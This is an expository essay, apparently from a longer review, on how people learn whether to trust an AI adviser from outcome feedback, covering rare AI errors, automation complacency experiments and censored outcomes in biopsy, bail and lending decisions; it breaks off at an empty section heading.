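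Frequent feedback on financial advice can still mislead. Investors can check prices every day, but fund companies close their worst funds, so the average past return of the remaining funds is higher than the average for all funds. An investor judging an AI adviser by the funds it recommended would need to include those that have since closed.

### Single results or pooled results

Waiting for several results should help when each one is noisy. *Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four inventory management experiments in which more frequent feedback made decisions worse when demand was random. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first, in which 76 students ran a shop selling a perishable product. Some students placed orders and saw results every day, and others every three or six days. Every student saw sales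 figures for each day, but those who got them daily earned less, especially when demand varied widely. They seemed to give too much weight to the previous day.

The students who saw results less often also had fewer chances to change their orders, so they may have done better simply because they couldn't react to each day's sales. *Impulse Balance and Multiple-Period Feedback in the Newsvendor Game* supports this explanation. It reports that people order closer to the best amount when they must keep the same order for several periods.

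Frequent feedback also takes effort to process. *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance* (Lam, DeRue and colleagues, 2011) found that performance rose with feedback frequency up to a point and then fell, as people put less effort into the task.

Pooling results over more cases gives a user a more reliable estimate of an AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, its score will typically be off by about 13 percentage points over 10 cases, 8 over 25 and 4 over 100. A user who is right 70% of the time could easily conclude from 10 cases that the AI is the weaker of the two. Trust is also noisy if the user adjusts it after every result. Under the error-driven rule, it would keep fluctuating around the AI's true accuracy by about 9 points with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 17 with a rate of 0.3.

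However, Biswas and colleagues found that most estimates of the AI's accuracy didn't change after a result. Pooling would do little for people who already ignore single results, though seeing a total large enough to take seriously might help them.

Pooling makes it harder to tell which decision led to which result, as it did for the students who heard their tones in batches. It also makes people slower to notice that an AI has become worse.

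A user could learn from both single and pooled results. They could review each result alongside the original case, the recommendation and their own first judgment, but change their general policy on following the AI only after a set number of cases. This is plausible because people in the inventory experiments did better when they couldn't act on every fluctuation, but researchers would still have to test it with AI advice.

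## When the AI is seldom wrong

Even with prompt and clear outcomes, users learn little about an AI's mistakes if it rarely makes any. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of cases. The chance that a user sees no errors in 50 cases is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

More than a third of users would finish the 50 cases without seeing an error, and another 37% would see exactly one.

| AI's error rate | Chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
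|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

A user who has seen 50 right answers in a row still has only a rough idea of the error rate. Under the statistical "rule of three", the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n after n cases without an error. For 50 cases that is 6%, because an AI with a 6% error rate would get through 50 cases without a mistake about 5% of the time.

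The user has still learned something about the AI's overall accuracy. A run of 50 right answers is about 70 times as likely from an AI with a 2% error rate as from one with a 10% error rate. But the run contains no examples of mistakes, so the user can't learn from it which recommendations to doubt. An AI with a 2% error rate would take 1,250 cases to make the 25 or so errors that each participant saw in the dot-counting experiment.

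### How many cases a comparison takes

Suppose an employer wants to know whether an AI is more than 90% accurate, and its true accuracy is 95%. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of checked cases needed is

((1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 240

Telling a 95% accurate AI from a 90% accurate one would take about 435 cases per AI, with each AI tested on its own set of cases. Users form opinions long before that. After 20 cases with each, the less accurate AI would have the better record 17% of the time, and the two would be tied another 21%.

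The same arithmetic applies to each type of case. A loan officer who decides 20 applications a week would need 12 weeks to collect 240 results, even if every result came back immediately. If one application in ten comes from a self-employed person, collecting 240 results for that group would take more than two years. An AI could be noticeably worse at these applications for a long time before the officer had good evidence of it.

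### Why only disagreements count

To decide whether to follow the AI or themselves, users need to know which of them is right more often. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the user 90%, on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they could expect the following:

| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| AI wrong | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When they agree, both records gain a success or both gain a failure, so the difference between the records doesn't change. Only the 14 disagreements affect it, and the AI is right in 68% of those. By the same standards as before, it takes about 59 disagreements, or about 420 cases in all, to show that this is better than an even split.

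Users who want to learn when to overrule the AI have even fewer useful cases, because they need ones where the AI was wrong and they were right. In 100 cases, there are four or five of these with the 95% accurate AI and about two with a 98% accurate AI, and a user would have to notice what those two had in common to learn from them.

With the 98% AI, this user would be right in only 16% of disagreements. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad should therefore always follow the AI's advice, and would get fewer than two more cases in 100 wrong than someone who could spot every mistake. Those extra errors are a nuisance if they are badly worded emails, but serious if they are missed tumors.

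### Rare events learned from experience

People who learn about a rare event from their own experience tend to act as if it were rarer than it is. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabeled buttons, one for each gamble, and clicking a button showed them a random payoff from its gamble. They could click as often as they liked before making a choice for real money, and typically stopped after about 15 clicks.

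One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose it, compared with 28% of those who had clicked the buttons. An AI user deciding whether to check an answer faces a similar choice between a little effort every time and a small chance of a serious mistake.

Most of the students who clicked had seen too few bad results. Across the experiment's six choices, 78% of samples contained the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the example above, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Hertwig and colleagues explain that a small sample is more likely to underrepresent a rare event than to overrepresent it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about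 392 will see the event at most once and about 323 will see it more than twice.

Hertwig and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Ido Erev that was closer to using an AI every day. Participants repeatedly chose between two buttons and saw the result each time. One button always paid $3 and the other had an 80% chance of paying $4, so the rare event was getting nothing. Participants chose the risky button 63% of the time. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described the same choice in words, only 20% of people took the risk.

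Fox and Hadar argued that the gap comes from sampling error. On this view, people who have rarely seen an event respond sensibly to the evidence they have, and telling them the odds should solve the problem. Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and argue that sampling error isn't the whole explanation.

Erev describes an experiment in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* in which participants read the odds and then chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The share who took the gamble rose from 49% before they saw any results to 65% after five rounds with results. They already knew the odds, so the results gave them no new information about the gamble. A stated error rate may likewise have less influence on AI users once they have seen a run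 of right answers.

Erev's explanation is that people base each choice on a small sample of their past experiences, even when they have had many. Most samples leave out an event with probability p if their size is below

log(0.5) ÷ log(1 − p)

This means samples of up to 13 cases for a 5% event, and up to 34 for an AI with a 2% error rate. A user who has seen several errors over the years could therefore still act as if there had been none.

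Trust ratings fall right after a rare event, as they did among the pharmacists, but people's choices can become most cautious later. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, report experiments in which 128 people chose 100 times between a safe option and a gamble with a rare, extreme result. After a rare loss, people were least likely to avoid the gamble three rounds later and most likely to avoid it 11 to 16 rounds later. Erev and Marx favor the explanation that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Just after a loss, people have few such situations to draw on, so those situations are less likely to include another loss. Nobody seems to have checked whether reliance on an AI follows the same pattern, but measuring reliance only on the next case could miss part of the reaction.

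People's stated beliefs can also differ from their behavior. Erev and Marx note that people usually overestimate the probability of rare events when asked to estimate it, but choose as if the events were less likely than they are. They attribute the overestimates partly to the question, which brings the event to mind, and partly to random errors, which can only push an estimate near 0% upwards. A user might therefore rate an AI as less accurate than it is and still fail to check its answers.

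### Missing the failures of a reliable aid

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have long worried that people stop watching systems that rarely fail. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) tested 65 engineering students in a flight simulator. The students had to steer, manage fuel and watch four gauges for malfunctions, and each faced 48 malfunctions in half an hour. For 52 of them, an alarm flagged malfunctions but missed some, which the students had to catch themselves.

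| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Malfunctions it missed (of 48) | Share of those that students caught | Malfunctions both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 15 | 75% | 8% |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 7% |
| 88% | 6 | 58% | 5% |
| 94% | 3 | 51% | 3% |

Students caught a smaller share of the alarm's failures as it became more reliable, but the differences could be due to chance. The figure for the best alarm comes from only 13 students, who each faced three failures. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that a better alarm can reduce total missed malfunctions even if people watch it less carefully.

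Students with the two best alarms also underestimated them. They put the 88% alarm at 80% and the 94% alarm at 87%, so a belief that the alarm was perfect was not the reason they missed failures.

Other experiments disagree about whether reliability matters:

- Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's ability to notice failures on a simulated aviation display. With highly reliable systems, they got worse with experience.
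- *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports that 96 people noticed failures about equally often on displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each person watched all three at once, and may have formed a single opinion of the whole system.
- Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found no clear difference between an aid that caught 56% of malfunctions and one that caught 88%, as long as the rate stayed constant. When the aid switched between those two rates every ten minutes, people soon noticed more than 80% of its failures, far more than with a constant aid.

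Most of these systems failed far more often than an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases. In a study closer to that situation, *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made two mistakes. Only 34% of participants noticed when it missed a target, and 67% noticed when it raised a false alarm. The study did not include a less reliable system for comparison, so it shows that people often miss rare failures, but not that they miss them because they are rare.

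Participants who overlooked the system's failures came to trust it more, while those who noticed them came to trust it less. An overlooked error looks to the user like another success. Outcome feedback could correct this by informing users of failures they missed.

People in these experiments mostly watched for failures while doing other things, whereas someone taking advice decides on every case. The evidence for decision aids is weaker. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people rejected wrong advice somewhat less often when it came from the more reliable of two aids, but only when the aid displayed the most information about its reasoning. The overall effect of reliability was not statistically significant.

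As AI becomes more accurate, employers may also have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026).

### Showing users more errors than the AI makes

An organization can show users more of an AI's errors by selecting them for review. Suppose a clinic has the results for 1,000 skin lesions, and its AI was wrong about 20 of them. The clinic could show doctors those 20 errors with 20 right answers. Doctors would then see as many errors in 40 cases as they would normally see in 1,000.

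They might notice, for instance, that the AI often goes wrong on blurred photographs. Suppose 80% of its errors involve a blurred photograph, compared with 20% of its right answers:

| | All 1,000 cases | The 40 review cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred, AI wrong | 16 | 16 |
| Blurred, AI right | 196 | 4 |
| Sharp, AI wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Sharp, AI right | 784 | 16 |
| AI's error rate on blurred photographs | 7.5% | 80% |
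| AI's error rate on sharp photographs | 0.5% | 20% |

The doctors would be right to conclude that blur is a warning sign, but if they overruled the AI on every blurred photograph, they would correct 16 errors and reject 196 right answers. The review set can still help them tell likely errors from likely right answers, because blur is still four times as common among the errors. But it distorts the overall error rate, which could make them too reluctant to follow the AI in general.

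The clinic can prevent some of this by telling doctors how it chose the cases. Each right answer in the review represents 49 in practice, so the odds of an error on a blurred photograph are 4 to 49, rather than 4 to 1 as in the review. Few people would work this out, so the clinic should state the real error rates for blurred and sharp photographs. That may not be enough, because the people in Erev's experiment knew the odds and still let recent results sway them. Showing the AI's record in ordinary practice next to the review might help.

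Organizations can also plant known errors to test whether people catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this when natural errors are too rare, and compares it to the simulated emergencies that reactor operators face when they requalify. A test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. The clean cases are needed because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Collecting 100 natural errors from an AI with a 2% error rate would take about 5,000 cases.

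Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether seeing errors in training helps. They analyzed data from 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In one group's training, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave feedback after each training unit to make sure the students noticed the misses. The aid made no mistakes in the other group's training.

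In the main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% and 18% overlooked it. The first group learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training, but most of them overlooked a fault in the process.

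The training didn't help with a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of students followed it, with little difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed. A review of past errors may therefore need to include every kind of mistake that users should learn to catch. Bahner and colleagues didn't measure how often students thought the aid failed, so we can't tell from their experiment whether seeing extra errors made students too suspicious of it.

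## Why overriding the AI can hide whether it was right

Suppose an AI analyzes a photograph of a mole and recommends a biopsy. The doctor thinks the mole is harmless and sends the patient home. She has either missed a melanoma or spared the patient a needless procedure, but without a biopsy nobody learns which. If she had followed the recommendation, the laboratory result would have shown whether the AI was right.

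An outcome is censored when the decision itself keeps it unknown. A user who sees enough cases will eventually encounter rare errors, but extra cases don't reveal censored outcomes. The doctor could send a hundred such patients home and still not know how often the AI had been right about them. She does get a result whenever she performs a biopsy, even one that the AI advised against. She therefore learns about the AI only from the patients she chose to biopsy, who are not a random sample.

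The same problem arises in other fields. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) finds it in consumer finance, hiring and disease screening, where the missing results also distort the data used to retrain the AI. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. Computer scientists study an abstract version called "apple tasting", because you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner labels each item 1 or 0 and sees the correct label only after answering 1.

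### A doctor and an AI of unknown quality

To find out what a doctor in this position would come to believe about the AI, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model. The doctor knows that the AI is either better or worse than she is, but not which. The model has the following ingredients, shown here with illustrative values:

| Ingredient | Example |
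|---|---|
| p, the share of patients who need a biopsy because they have cancer | 30% |
| r, the lowest chance of cancer at which the doctor performs a biopsy | 30% |
| The doctor's accuracy | 85% |
| Accuracy of the better AI | 90% |
| Accuracy of the worse AI | 80% |
| b, the doctor's belief that she has the better AI | Changes with experience |

Each accuracy figure is both the sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and the specificity (the share of harmless moles cleared). The threshold r depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy. A threshold of 30% means a missed cancer is a little more than twice as bad.

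The same steps repeat for every patient:

1. The doctor forms her own opinion and sees the AI's recommendation.
2. She combines the two, using Bayes' rule and her current belief about the AI, to estimate the chance of cancer. She performs a biopsy if the chance is at least r.
3. If she performs a biopsy, she sees the result and updates her belief about the AI. If she doesn't, her belief stays the same.

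Suppose the AI recommends a biopsy that the doctor thinks unnecessary. If she were certain that she had the better AI, she would calculate the odds of cancer as

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.68

which is a 40% chance, so she would perform the biopsy. If she were certain that she had the worse AI, the chance would be 23% and she would decline. She changes sides when her belief passes 50%. At that point the AI's expected accuracy is 85%, the same as hers, so the two opinions cancel out and the chance of cancer remains 30%.

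When p differs from r, there is also a middle range of belief in which neither side always prevails. With p = 25% and r still at 30%, the doctor settles conflicts as follows:

| Belief that the AI is the better one | Only the AI suspects cancer | Only the doctor suspects cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Above 79% | Biopsy | No biopsy |
| 15% to 79% | No biopsy | No biopsy |
| Below 15% | No biopsy | Biopsy |

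In the middle range, the doctor performs a biopsy only if both she and the AI suspect cancer, because when they disagree, the chance of cancer stays too close to 25% to justify one. If p were 35% instead, the chance of cancer would be above r even when they disagreed, so in the middle range she would perform a biopsy whenever either of them suspected cancer.

### Why false alarms dominate what the doctor sees

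When the doctor trusts the AI enough to follow it whenever they disagree, she performs a biopsy only if it recommends one. Each biopsy shows her whether the AI found a cancer or raised a false alarm, but she never learns which of the moles it cleared were harmless and which were cancers it missed.

A confirmed cancer is weak evidence for the better AI, which flags 90% of cancers compared with 80% for the worse one. A false alarm is strong evidence against it, because the better AI flags only 10% of harmless moles and the worse one 20%. In log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up, her belief changes by

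after a confirmed cancer: ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) ≈ +0.118

after a false alarm: ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ −0.693

If a belief starts at 50%, one confirmed cancer raises it to 53% and one false alarm lowers it to 33%. About 5.9 confirmed cancers are needed to offset one false alarm.

Whether her belief tends to rise or fall therefore depends on how many cancers the AI finds per false alarm. That ratio depends on p as well as on the AI's quality:

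| Patients who have cancer | Better AI: cancers found and false alarms per 100 patients | Cancers per false alarm | Worse AI: cancers found and false alarms | Cancers per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 and 7 | 3.9 | 24 and 14 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45 and 5 | 9.0 | 40 and 10 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 63 and 3 | 21 | 56 and 6 | 9.3 |

When p is 50%, the better AI exceeds the break-even ratio of 5.9 and the worse one falls short, so the doctor's belief moves in the right direction with both. At 30%, both fall short because most patients are healthy, which gives even a good AI many chances to raise a false alarm and few to find a cancer. At 70%, both exceed the ratio, so the worse AI also looks good.

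To find the exact thresholds, de Véricourt and Gurkan calculate the expected change in log-odds per patient while the doctor follows the AI:

p × sensitivity × ln(sensitivity of better ÷ sensitivity of worse) + (1 − p) × false alarm rate × ln(false alarm rate of better ÷ false alarm rate of worse)

The sensitivity and false alarm rate outside the logarithms are those of the AI she actually has. Setting the expression to zero for the better AI gives the threshold p_B:

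p × 0.9 × 0.118 = (1 − p) × 0.1 × 0.693

p_B = 0.0693 ÷ (0.1060 + 0.0693) ≈ 0.40

The same calculation for the worse AI gives p_W:

p × 0.8 × 0.118 = (1 − p) × 0.2 × 0.693

p_W = 0.1386 ÷ (0.0942 + 0.1386) ≈ 0.60

Making both AIs more accurate barely changes these thresholds. If the better AI were 99% accurate and the worse one 98%, p_B would be about 0.41 and p_W about 0.58.

### What the doctor ends up believing

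The thresholds apply to a doctor who follows the AI. If her belief in the AI falls far enough, she starts overruling it whenever they disagree. She then chooses patients for biopsy by her own judgment alone, so she also sees whether the AI was right when it advised against a biopsy that she performed. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that in this range her belief moves toward the truth on average, whatever the value of p.

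When a doctor overrules the AI's advice to biopsy and sends the patient home, she doesn't find out whether the AI was right. This slows her learning but doesn't bias it. Her learning becomes biased when she follows the AI, because then none of its correct advice against biopsies is confirmed.

Combining the ranges gives the long-run results:

| | Low p | High p |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI | At or below p_B, her belief wavers forever | Above p_B, she becomes certain that it is better |
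| Worse AI | At or below p_W, she becomes certain that it is worse | Above p_W, she becomes certain one way or the other, and may be wrong |

In the example, p is 30% and p_B about 40%, so a doctor with the better AI keeps switching between following and overruling it. While she follows it, 100 patients produce 27 confirmed cancers and 7 false alarms, which together lower her log-odds by about 1.7 on average. When her belief drops below 50%, she starts overruling the AI and biopsies the 36 patients in 100 who she herself suspects have cancer. The AI's recommendation is right for about 32 of them and wrong for about 4, which raises her log-odds by about 1.3. Once her belief rises above 50%, she follows the AI again, and the false alarms lower her belief again.

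Since her belief never settles, these upward and downward pushes must balance in the long run, which happens only if she overrules the AI about 56% of the time and follows it the other 44%. Her accuracy would average about 87%, compared with 90% if she always followed the AI and 85% if she never did.

A different p wouldn't necessarily help this doctor. The model assumes that she should follow the better AI in every conflict and the worse one in none. With her accuracy and a threshold r of 30%, this holds only when p is between about 23% and 38%, all of which is below p_B. She could become certain about the better AI only if r were above about 32%. Wavering is therefore a particular risk when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, because people then act on a low probability.

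Lending can produce the opposite failure. Suppose 70% of applicants would repay a loan, and a loan officer with 85% accuracy lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 70%. If the officer follows the worse AI's advice, 100 applications lead to 56 repaid loans and 6 defaults. The AI also turns away 14 applicants who would have repaid, but the bank never sees this. The officer sees 9.3 repaid loans per default, which looks more like the better AI's record.

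An officer who starts out following this AI will tend to become more confident in it, while one who starts out overruling it will tend to learn the truth about it. Luck in the early cases can switch an officer from following to overruling, or the reverse, so two equally skilled officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same AI and keep them.

### An AI whose lone warnings go unchecked

Sometimes the doctor should combine her opinion with the AI's instead of choosing between them. Suppose she doesn't know whether her AI is sensitive, flagging 95% of cancers but also 40% of harmless moles, or selective, flagging 60% of cancers and only 5% of harmless moles. If p and r are both 30%, she should perform a biopsy with the sensitive AI only if she and the AI both suspect cancer, and with the selective AI if either does.

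If she believes she has the sensitive AI, she checks only patients whom she suspects and the AI flags. Every result then strengthens that belief, because the sensitive AI flags more patients both with and without cancer, making confirmed cancers and false alarms more likely. If she actually has the selective AI, she could keep ignoring its warnings about patients she doesn't suspect, even though each of those patients has a 48% chance of cancer.

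De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor with a sensitive AI always recognizes its type in the long run. If the AI is selective, she may become certain of the wrong type, and she always does if p is low enough.

### What mistrust changes

The doctor in the basic model has no prejudice against the AI. De Véricourt and Gurkan add mistrust in two ways. In the first, she gives her own opinion more weight than Bayes' rule would. This changes the levels of belief at which she overrules the AI. But if the extra weight is moderate, her belief still wavers or settles in the long run under the same conditions as in the basic model, because what she can see still depends on whose opinion prevails.

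In the second version, she overreacts to the AI's errors, counting each as more than one when she updates her belief. This does change the conclusions. In the biopsy example, if she gives an error more than about 1.5 times its proper weight, even the evidence she sees while overruling the AI lowers her belief. Instead of wavering, she becomes certain that the AI is worse than she is, even though it is better.

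The same mistrust can protect against a bad AI. In the lending example, if the officer gives each error about 1.6 times its proper weight, the defaults outweigh the repaid loans and the officer always finds out that the AI is worse. The right amount of mistrust therefore depends on which AI the person has, and they are still trying to learn that.

### Overriding without aversion

The doctor may keep overruling a better AI after hundreds of patients because she lacks opportunities to learn, and overruling it can reinforce the problem. An observer might conclude that she dislikes algorithms, but in the basic model she would treat a human colleague with the same record in exactly the same way. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), which announced the research, makes this point about algorithm aversion.

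Anyone testing for algorithm aversion has to decide whether to judge the doctor's behavior against the full record or only the part she has seen. The full record, including what would have happened to patients who had no biopsy, may favor the AI even if the part she has seen does not. An experiment could separate algorithm aversion from the effect of censored outcomes by showing her those outcomes. If she then stopped overruling the AI, their absence would be the more likely cause of her earlier behavior.

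*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined bail decisions, where researchers had to account for observing outcomes only selectively. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These results fit the idea that many judges never learn when to override, but they don't show why.

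One way to investigate, based on the model, is to compare lenient overrides with harsh ones. Judges can find out whether they were wrong to release a defendant against the algorithm's advice, but not whether they were wrong to detain one. If missing outcomes are the cause, experience should correct lenient overrides more than harsh ones, a difference that a general aversion to algorithms wouldn't produce.

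People may also override an AI that they know to be better. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who forecast using their own information and an algorithm's. Low-skilled workers would forecast best by following the algorithm, but following it can make them look unskilled, so they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. Showing these workers more outcomes wouldn't remove the incentive, although it might help an employer spot unjustified overrides.

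### The assumptions behind the result

The doctor's failure to learn depends heavily on an assumption that de Véricourt and Gurkan call "verification bias". She updates her belief only when a biopsy verifies the AI's advice, even though her other patients also provide evidence. With p at 30%, the better AI recommends biopsies for 34 patients in 100 and the worse one for 38, so each recommendation against a biopsy is slight evidence that she has the better AI. She could also learn from how often the AI agrees with her, much as users without any feedback do.

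De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who makes full use of these clues always identifies the AI correctly in the long run. In their biopsy example, a doctor who uses the clues only partly would still recognize the better AI if she gave unverified patients more than about 38% of the weight that Bayes' rule assigns them. Censored outcomes therefore cause the failure only when doctors also tend to neglect the clues. The model can't be used to measure how strong that tendency is in real doctors.

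The doctor in the model can use those clues properly because she knows how common cancer is among her patients, how accurate each kind of AI would be and how accurate she is herself. Her errors are also independent of the AI's. A real doctor could easily be wrong about her own accuracy. If she were 85% accurate but believed she was 95% accurate, she would overrule the better AI in the example even after becoming certain that it was 90% accurate.

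This analysis also assumes that the AI's quality stays fixed. In practice, a software update might turn a worse AI into a better one, or the mix of patients might change. Long experience from before the change would make the doctor slow to notice it, as in the counting models of trust, and censoring would slow her further by hiding some of the results that contradict that experience.

Finally, the doctor does what seems best for each patient and never performs a biopsy just to test the AI. If she checked some patients at random, she would learn about the recommendations she currently rejects. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) describes such direct exploration as highly problematic in medicine and possible only at certain stages of development, for example in a controlled study. The assumption that she never experiments is more reasonable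 for biopsies than for, say, product recommendations, where a bad experiment does little harm.

The theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of cases, and learning can be slow even when it succeeds. If p and r were both 50%, the doctor would eventually recognize the better AI, but going from 50% to 99% sure would take about 250 patients on average.

### Whether anyone could tell from the records

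A hospital might try to settle the matter by examining the records itself. Babichenko (2026) asks in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* whether an outside observer can tell if a decision-maker or an adviser is better informed when only the chosen option produces a result. The observer sees every decision, recommendation and available result, but doesn't know in advance how good each party's information is.

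In one of Babichenko's examples, the choice is between a safe option and a risky project that is worth taking if its chance of success is above 50%. Three situations occur equally often, and two different worlds produce identical records:

| Adviser's recommendation | Decision | Chance of success if the adviser knows more | Chance of success if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% (never seen) | 40% (never seen) |
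| Risky | Safe | 80% (never seen) | 40% (never seen) |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

The decision-maker keeps turning down good projects in the first world, but the same refusals are wise in the second. The observer can't tell the two worlds apart, because they see only that the projects both parties support succeed 80% of the time. Knowing the overall success rate doesn't help either, because the average over all three situations is 53% in both worlds.

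This obstacle is more basic than the one facing the doctor in the earlier model. She could work out which AI she had because she knew exactly what the two possibilities were, and she failed only if she neglected unverified patients. An observer without that knowledge can use all the data correctly and still be unable to tell which AI it is observing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about comparing people with algorithms. When a person, such as a judge, acts on information that the algorithm lacks, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

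Babichenko then assumes that both parties act strategically. Each wants the observer to judge it the better informed, and the observer awards points after every case according to a fixed rule. When the choice is between a safe and a risky option, a suitable rule identifies the better-informed party in the long run if the adviser commits first, but no such rule exists if the decision-maker commits first. An adviser who knows that a safe choice was a mistake cannot prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out.

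An AI that gives its recommendation before the doctor decides matches the favorable order, but the rule that works scores the adviser only when the decision-maker takes the risky option. To win under this rule, a better-informed doctor would sometimes have to perform a biopsy she believed was needless, just to show that the AI was wrong to recommend it.

When both parties choose at the same time between two options, a rule can identify the better-informed party, but no rule that does so can guarantee more than half the benefit of good decisions, and choosing at random would already achieve half. Babichenko finds that this conflict disappears if both parties also forecast the result of the action taken, because an observer can compare those forecasts with what happened.

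## How people learn from missing outcomes, and how to recover them

De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor misjudges the AI only if she fails to account for the patients she didn't biopsy. Psychologists and economists have studied what real people do in her position, usually by asking them to pick companies, job applicants or investments and showing them results only for the ones they picked. Some people fill in the missing results with what they expected, while others treat the results they saw as typical of all cases.

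### Filling in the missing results

In an experiment reported in *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007), 64 people tried to pick out profitable companies using four numerical facts about each. Half of the companies were profitable. One group trained on 120 companies and saw every result. The other trained on 240 but saw results only for the companies they selected. Both groups then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The group that had seen every result selected 52% of them, and the other group selected 33%. These details come from Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*.

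Elwin and colleagues explain the gap by "constructivist coding", in which people who don't see a result remember the one they expected. Suppose someone selects 50 of 100 companies, and 40 of those turn out to be profitable, while 10 of the 50 rejected companies are also profitable. If this person remembers every rejected company as unprofitable, they will think that 40% of companies are profitable instead of 50%, and they will become choosier. A model based on this idea predicted a selection rate of 34%, almost exactly the second group's actual rate.

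Ghaffarzadegan simulated how the bias builds up. The simulated person selects every company that looks better than some cutoff, and moves the cutoff after each mistake they notice. They raise it after selecting a bad company. They should also lower it after rejecting a good one, but they never find out about those mistakes, so the cutoff only goes up. The simulation matched the real selection rate only when the simulated person underestimated how many good companies they had turned away.

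Elwin and colleagues nevertheless found that missing results didn't impair performance. The second group had twice as many training cases, and a cutoff that is too strict can reduce accuracy only slightly. For someone with a d′ of 2, selecting 33% of companies instead of 50% lowers accuracy from 84% to about 79%. But the share of good companies they miss rises from 16% to 38%, and a similar rise in missed cases would matter a great deal in melanoma screening.

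The bias also depends on how common good cases are. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. At base rates of 50% and 80%, but not at 20%, people who got feedback only after a positive decision made fewer positive decisions than people who got full feedback. This makes sense because when only one case in five is positive, most rejections are correct, and assuming so does little harm. After 300 learning trials, performance differed little between full and partial feedback.

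Missing results may affect confidence more than accuracy. In Fischer and Budescu's *When do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (2005), 90 people made 1,200 decisions each in three formats, and the screening format tended to make people overconfident. The formats differed in how they presented information as well as in their feedback, so missing results may not fully explain the overconfidence.

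A user who overrides an AI is like someone who rejects a company. They overrode it because they expected to be right, and nothing happens afterwards to change their mind. *Why don't they learn?*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were correct and so build up many apparent successes. A doctor who has overridden 40 recommendations to biopsy could likewise come to feel she was right 40 times, even though she has no results for any of them.

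### Giving up too early

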